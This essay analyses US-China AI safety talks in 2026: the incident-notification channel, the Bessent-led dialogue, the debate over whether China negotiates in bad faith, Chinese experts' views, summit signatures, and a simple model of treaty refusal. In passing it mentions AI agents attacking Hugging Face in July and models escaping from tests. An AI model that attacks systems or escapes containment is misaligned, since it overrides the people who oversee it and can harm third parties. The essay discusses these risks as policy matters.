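Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic had begun briefing his administration on what its Mythos model could do. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the announcement was about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and named no particular danger.

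The White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, so the American account of it came from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but said they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other".

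Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. He and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, which was part of the trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. China's commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the countries' existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of a report about trade.

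In New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT, links the proposal to fears of cyberattacks, biological misuse, malfunctioning autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. China accepted within days. At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced the incident channel and another round of talks in November.

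*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical except for one term. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed to use the new name. Trump said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed what to call it.

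Neither government defined an incident or named the agency that would use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Under a definition that requires harm in the other country, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably not have counted, because both companies are American. If any serious escape from a test counts, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about a weakness in its own leading laboratory, perhaps before anyone had repaired it.

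On 10 November Bessent set out a more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Relations then worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The same day a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子) when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, according to China News Service.

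Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The meeting led to the unwritten understanding on military decisions, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails", but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes no examples of them. Trump also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". 聯合新聞網 reported that the next formal round would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result or confirmed that it took place.

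### The charge of bad faith

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, Chris McGuire argues that China uses safety talks, along with chip smuggling and the copying of American models, to catch up with the United States. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, puts China about eight months behind. He accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, but he thinks China's leaders care more about falling further behind.

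His main evidence is the Geneva talks. He writes that the Americans sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. Melanie Hart, a China specialist who has worked at the State Department, gives a similar account, saying the Chinese diplomats had no technical expertise and came to gather information.

Both accounts come from the American side, but they are first-hand evidence of what China wanted most in 2024. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believed about the risks, because a government can fear AI and also want chips. Hart's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. A delegation hoping to learn American technical secrets would have done better to put engineers in charge, since diplomats might not have recognised those secrets. Diplomats would have been better at finding out how worried the Americans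 were and what restrictions they planned.

McGuire's argument from arms control rests on a longer record. He says China has complied poorly with its existing commitments and leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to McGuire, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

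The history may explain China's reluctance, but it also shows that a government can understand a danger and still be reluctant. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union knew well what hydrogen bombs could do, yet they failed for years to agree on limits.

McGuire recommends a dialogue confined to safety, together with much stricter export controls that would widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, instead of waiting for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and fear detection enough to comply. The plan depends on China fearing American AI more than it fears being permanently behind. If its negotiators think as the PLA strategists do, they may conclude that the agreement is meant to keep China behind.

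### Who was reluctant, and when

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that American officials under Biden pushed hard to get AI safety onto the agenda and that Beijing at first gave them the "cold shoulder". Chinese officials disliked the export controls and did not want to discuss AI safety while competition was intensifying. They changed their minds when they realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking had little downside.

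McGuire writes that China has "long sought" a dialogue on AI safety. He and Gewirtz were both in a position to know, and they may be describing different years. But a government that saw such talks mainly as a route to American technology should have welcomed the invitation, so Gewirtz's account counts against that part of McGuire's case. It doesn't establish that Beijing was worried about AI, since indifferent officials might also agree to talks that required little of them.

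Gewirtz also blames Washington for the later freeze, saying that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety, which made talks impossible until they changed their minds because of Mythos. During the freeze, some well-connected Chinese experts asked for more contact. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official dialogue to be revived, according to AI Safety in China. A month later in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had signed several of the scientists' statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

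Chinese specialists were cautiously optimistic when Trump came to Beijing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted narrow agreements on risks the two countries clearly share. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She made this proposal four months before Bessent suggested the incident channel, so the idea already had support in Chinese policy circles.

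Sun Chenghao wanted to discuss unemployment, terrorist misuse of AI, and AI agents that escape control. Sun also wanted to bring Russia, Britain and France into the agreement on nuclear weapons. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by scientists from many countries. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

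Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the clearest account of what China might refuse. She favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods if both sides provide them, but rejects China "being folded passively" into assessments that Washington alone defines. She also opposes using safety as an excuse to restrict open models or scientific exchange. A negotiator who followed her advice could reject an American inspection scheme and still want to prevent cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

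None of these experts speaks for the government, and AI Safety in China, which collected their views, belongs to a community that wants the dialogue to succeed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who was less hopeful, told ChinaTalk in May that Chinese officials had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what they thought of it. Since Mythos, some contacts had told him that parts of the bureaucracy saw it as one more cyber problem, while others said officials were shaken. He had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain or a hotline, and preferred modest technical exchanges on how to test models. Even these exchanges carry some risk, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it.

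Sheehan suggested, as a "half-baked" idea, that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists with biological weapons because they don't see their country as the main target. Gewirtz disagreed, replying that the party feels deeply besieged and plans constantly for the worst, and that officials more likely doubt how much AI adds to existing weapons. Bessent had described the dialogue as a way to keep models from non-state actors. If Sheehan is right, the United States focused on a danger that worries Chinese officials less than it worries Americans, and a lukewarm response from China would be weak evidence of how much its officials fear other kinds of AI disaster.

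### Divided governments

The apparent bad faith may also come from how both governments divide up the subject. In 2024 China's foreign ministry handled AI as another topic in a difficult relationship. Geopolitechs compares this with earlier climate talks, which served partly to keep relations stable. The officials who understood model testing were in supporting roles, and those in charge had been trained to defend China's position on chips. That would produce roughly the meeting McGuire describes, whatever China's leaders thought about catastrophic risk.

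Washington's behaviour is also hard to interpret from outside. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over the dialogue from the security officials who had run the Geneva talks. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before a summit at which he hoped to advance the dialogue, and he later had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary over chips, according to The Straits Times. The departments involved have different goals, which may explain these moves, but a Chinese official could take them as proof that America talks about safety while trying to cripple its competitor.

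The move to the trade track also went against advice from both countries. McGuire insists that a safety dialogue must exclude export controls. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun suggested discussing high-end chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The officials who bargain over tariffs and farm goods now also lead the talks on AI risk. One advantage is that Bessent and He are senior enough to get a decision from their presidents. But they will find it hard to leave chips out, and any Chinese request for chips will seem to further support McGuire's argument.

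### Summits, panels and a new organisation

China and the United States have each signed three of the four main AI summit texts, though not the same three. Russia has missed most of the summits but can take part in talks at the United Nations.

| Meeting or body | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Seoul summit, May 2024, ministers' statement | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Absent |
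| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed | Refused to sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | An expert attended |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Supported both main editions | Supported the first but not the second | No expert on the panel |
| Vote to appoint the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | For | Against | For |

Whether a government signed these texts is poor evidence of how much it fears an AI catastrophe. By signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, China accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration did not commit any signatory to testing or delaying models. The Paris text focused much more on inclusion, sustainability and access than on catastrophe. China could sign it without expecting a disaster, and Britain declined to sign even though it had started the summits because of such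 risks. China's absence from the signatories in Seoul is just as ambiguous, because it had signed at Bletchley six months earlier and had no obvious reason to have become less worried.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Governments nominate members of its advisory panel, and Zeng Yi initially represented China. The report covers loss of control and biological weapons at length, so Chinese officials who want the technical arguments have an approved source.

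In August 2025, the General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel and a yearly dialogue open to every member state. The panel has 40 members, including Chinese, American and Russian specialists. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing them. American officials objected that the UN was exceeding its role, which is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Russia's vote in favour is equally hard to interpret, because Russia gained a seat for one of its experts and accepted no restriction. Russia's absence from the summits probably reflects the hosts' attitude to Moscow since the invasion of Ukraine more than any Russian view of AI.

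China has put more effort into its own World AI Cooperation Organization. This body gives developing countries a place in AI governance, which the first summits mostly did not, and gives China influence over the agenda. Cai's argument that governance must not become a club for a few technological powers is a reasonable case for such a body. But China is the only one of the 29 founders with a frontier laboratory, and the others have little power to make Chinese companies test or withhold a model. For now, the organization is better evidence of China's diplomatic aims than of its fear of AI. It would be stronger evidence of that fear if China used it to adopt safety rules that also bound Chinese developers.

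In September China's foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to play the central role and was also ready to continue talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. The two aims are compatible, but a safety agreement that only the United States and China can carry out doesn't need the approval of 190 other governments. If Beijing insisted on universal approval for an urgent measure, it would be reasonable to suspect it of stalling.

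### What a refusal reveals

A government can take a danger seriously and still reject a particular agreement. Suppose a government loses *c* in progress by signing, gains *v* in safety if the other side complies, and loses a further *d* if the other side cheats. If it thinks the chance of compliance is *q*, it should sign only when *qv* − (1 − *q*)*d* is greater than *c*.

With *c* at 20, *v* at 100 and *d* at 80, the government will agree only if it believes the other side is at least 56% likely to comply. Doubling its concern about AI, so that *v* is 200, lowers this threshold to 36%. A government that put the chance of compliance at 25% would refuse whether *v* was 100 or 200. A government with no concern about AI, for which *v* is zero, would refuse however much it trusted the other side. Outsiders would see the same refusal in all three cases.

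A Chinese request for chip concessions reveals little about whether the government is worried about AI risk. The concessions would offset some of what China would give up in an agreement, so even an indifferent government would ask for them. A better test would be an American offer of equal limits that both sides could check, without chip concessions, because China might accept it if worried but would have no reason to if indifferent. McGuire thinks nobody can currently verify an AI agreement. If he is right, the Americans cannot make this offer yet, and both countries have an honest reason to refuse an agreement.

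China's rejection of the slowdown that American executives proposed in September is weak evidence of how its leaders see AI risk, since the terms would have preserved the American lead. The incident channel is a better test because its terms are equal and setting it up requires almost nothing of either side, though this also means that agreeing to it proved very little. Using it would be harder. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and Beijing told Washington before the news leaked, Beijing would be admitting a failure to its main rival in order to reduce a shared danger. The United States will face the same choice, probably sooner, because its models are more capable.
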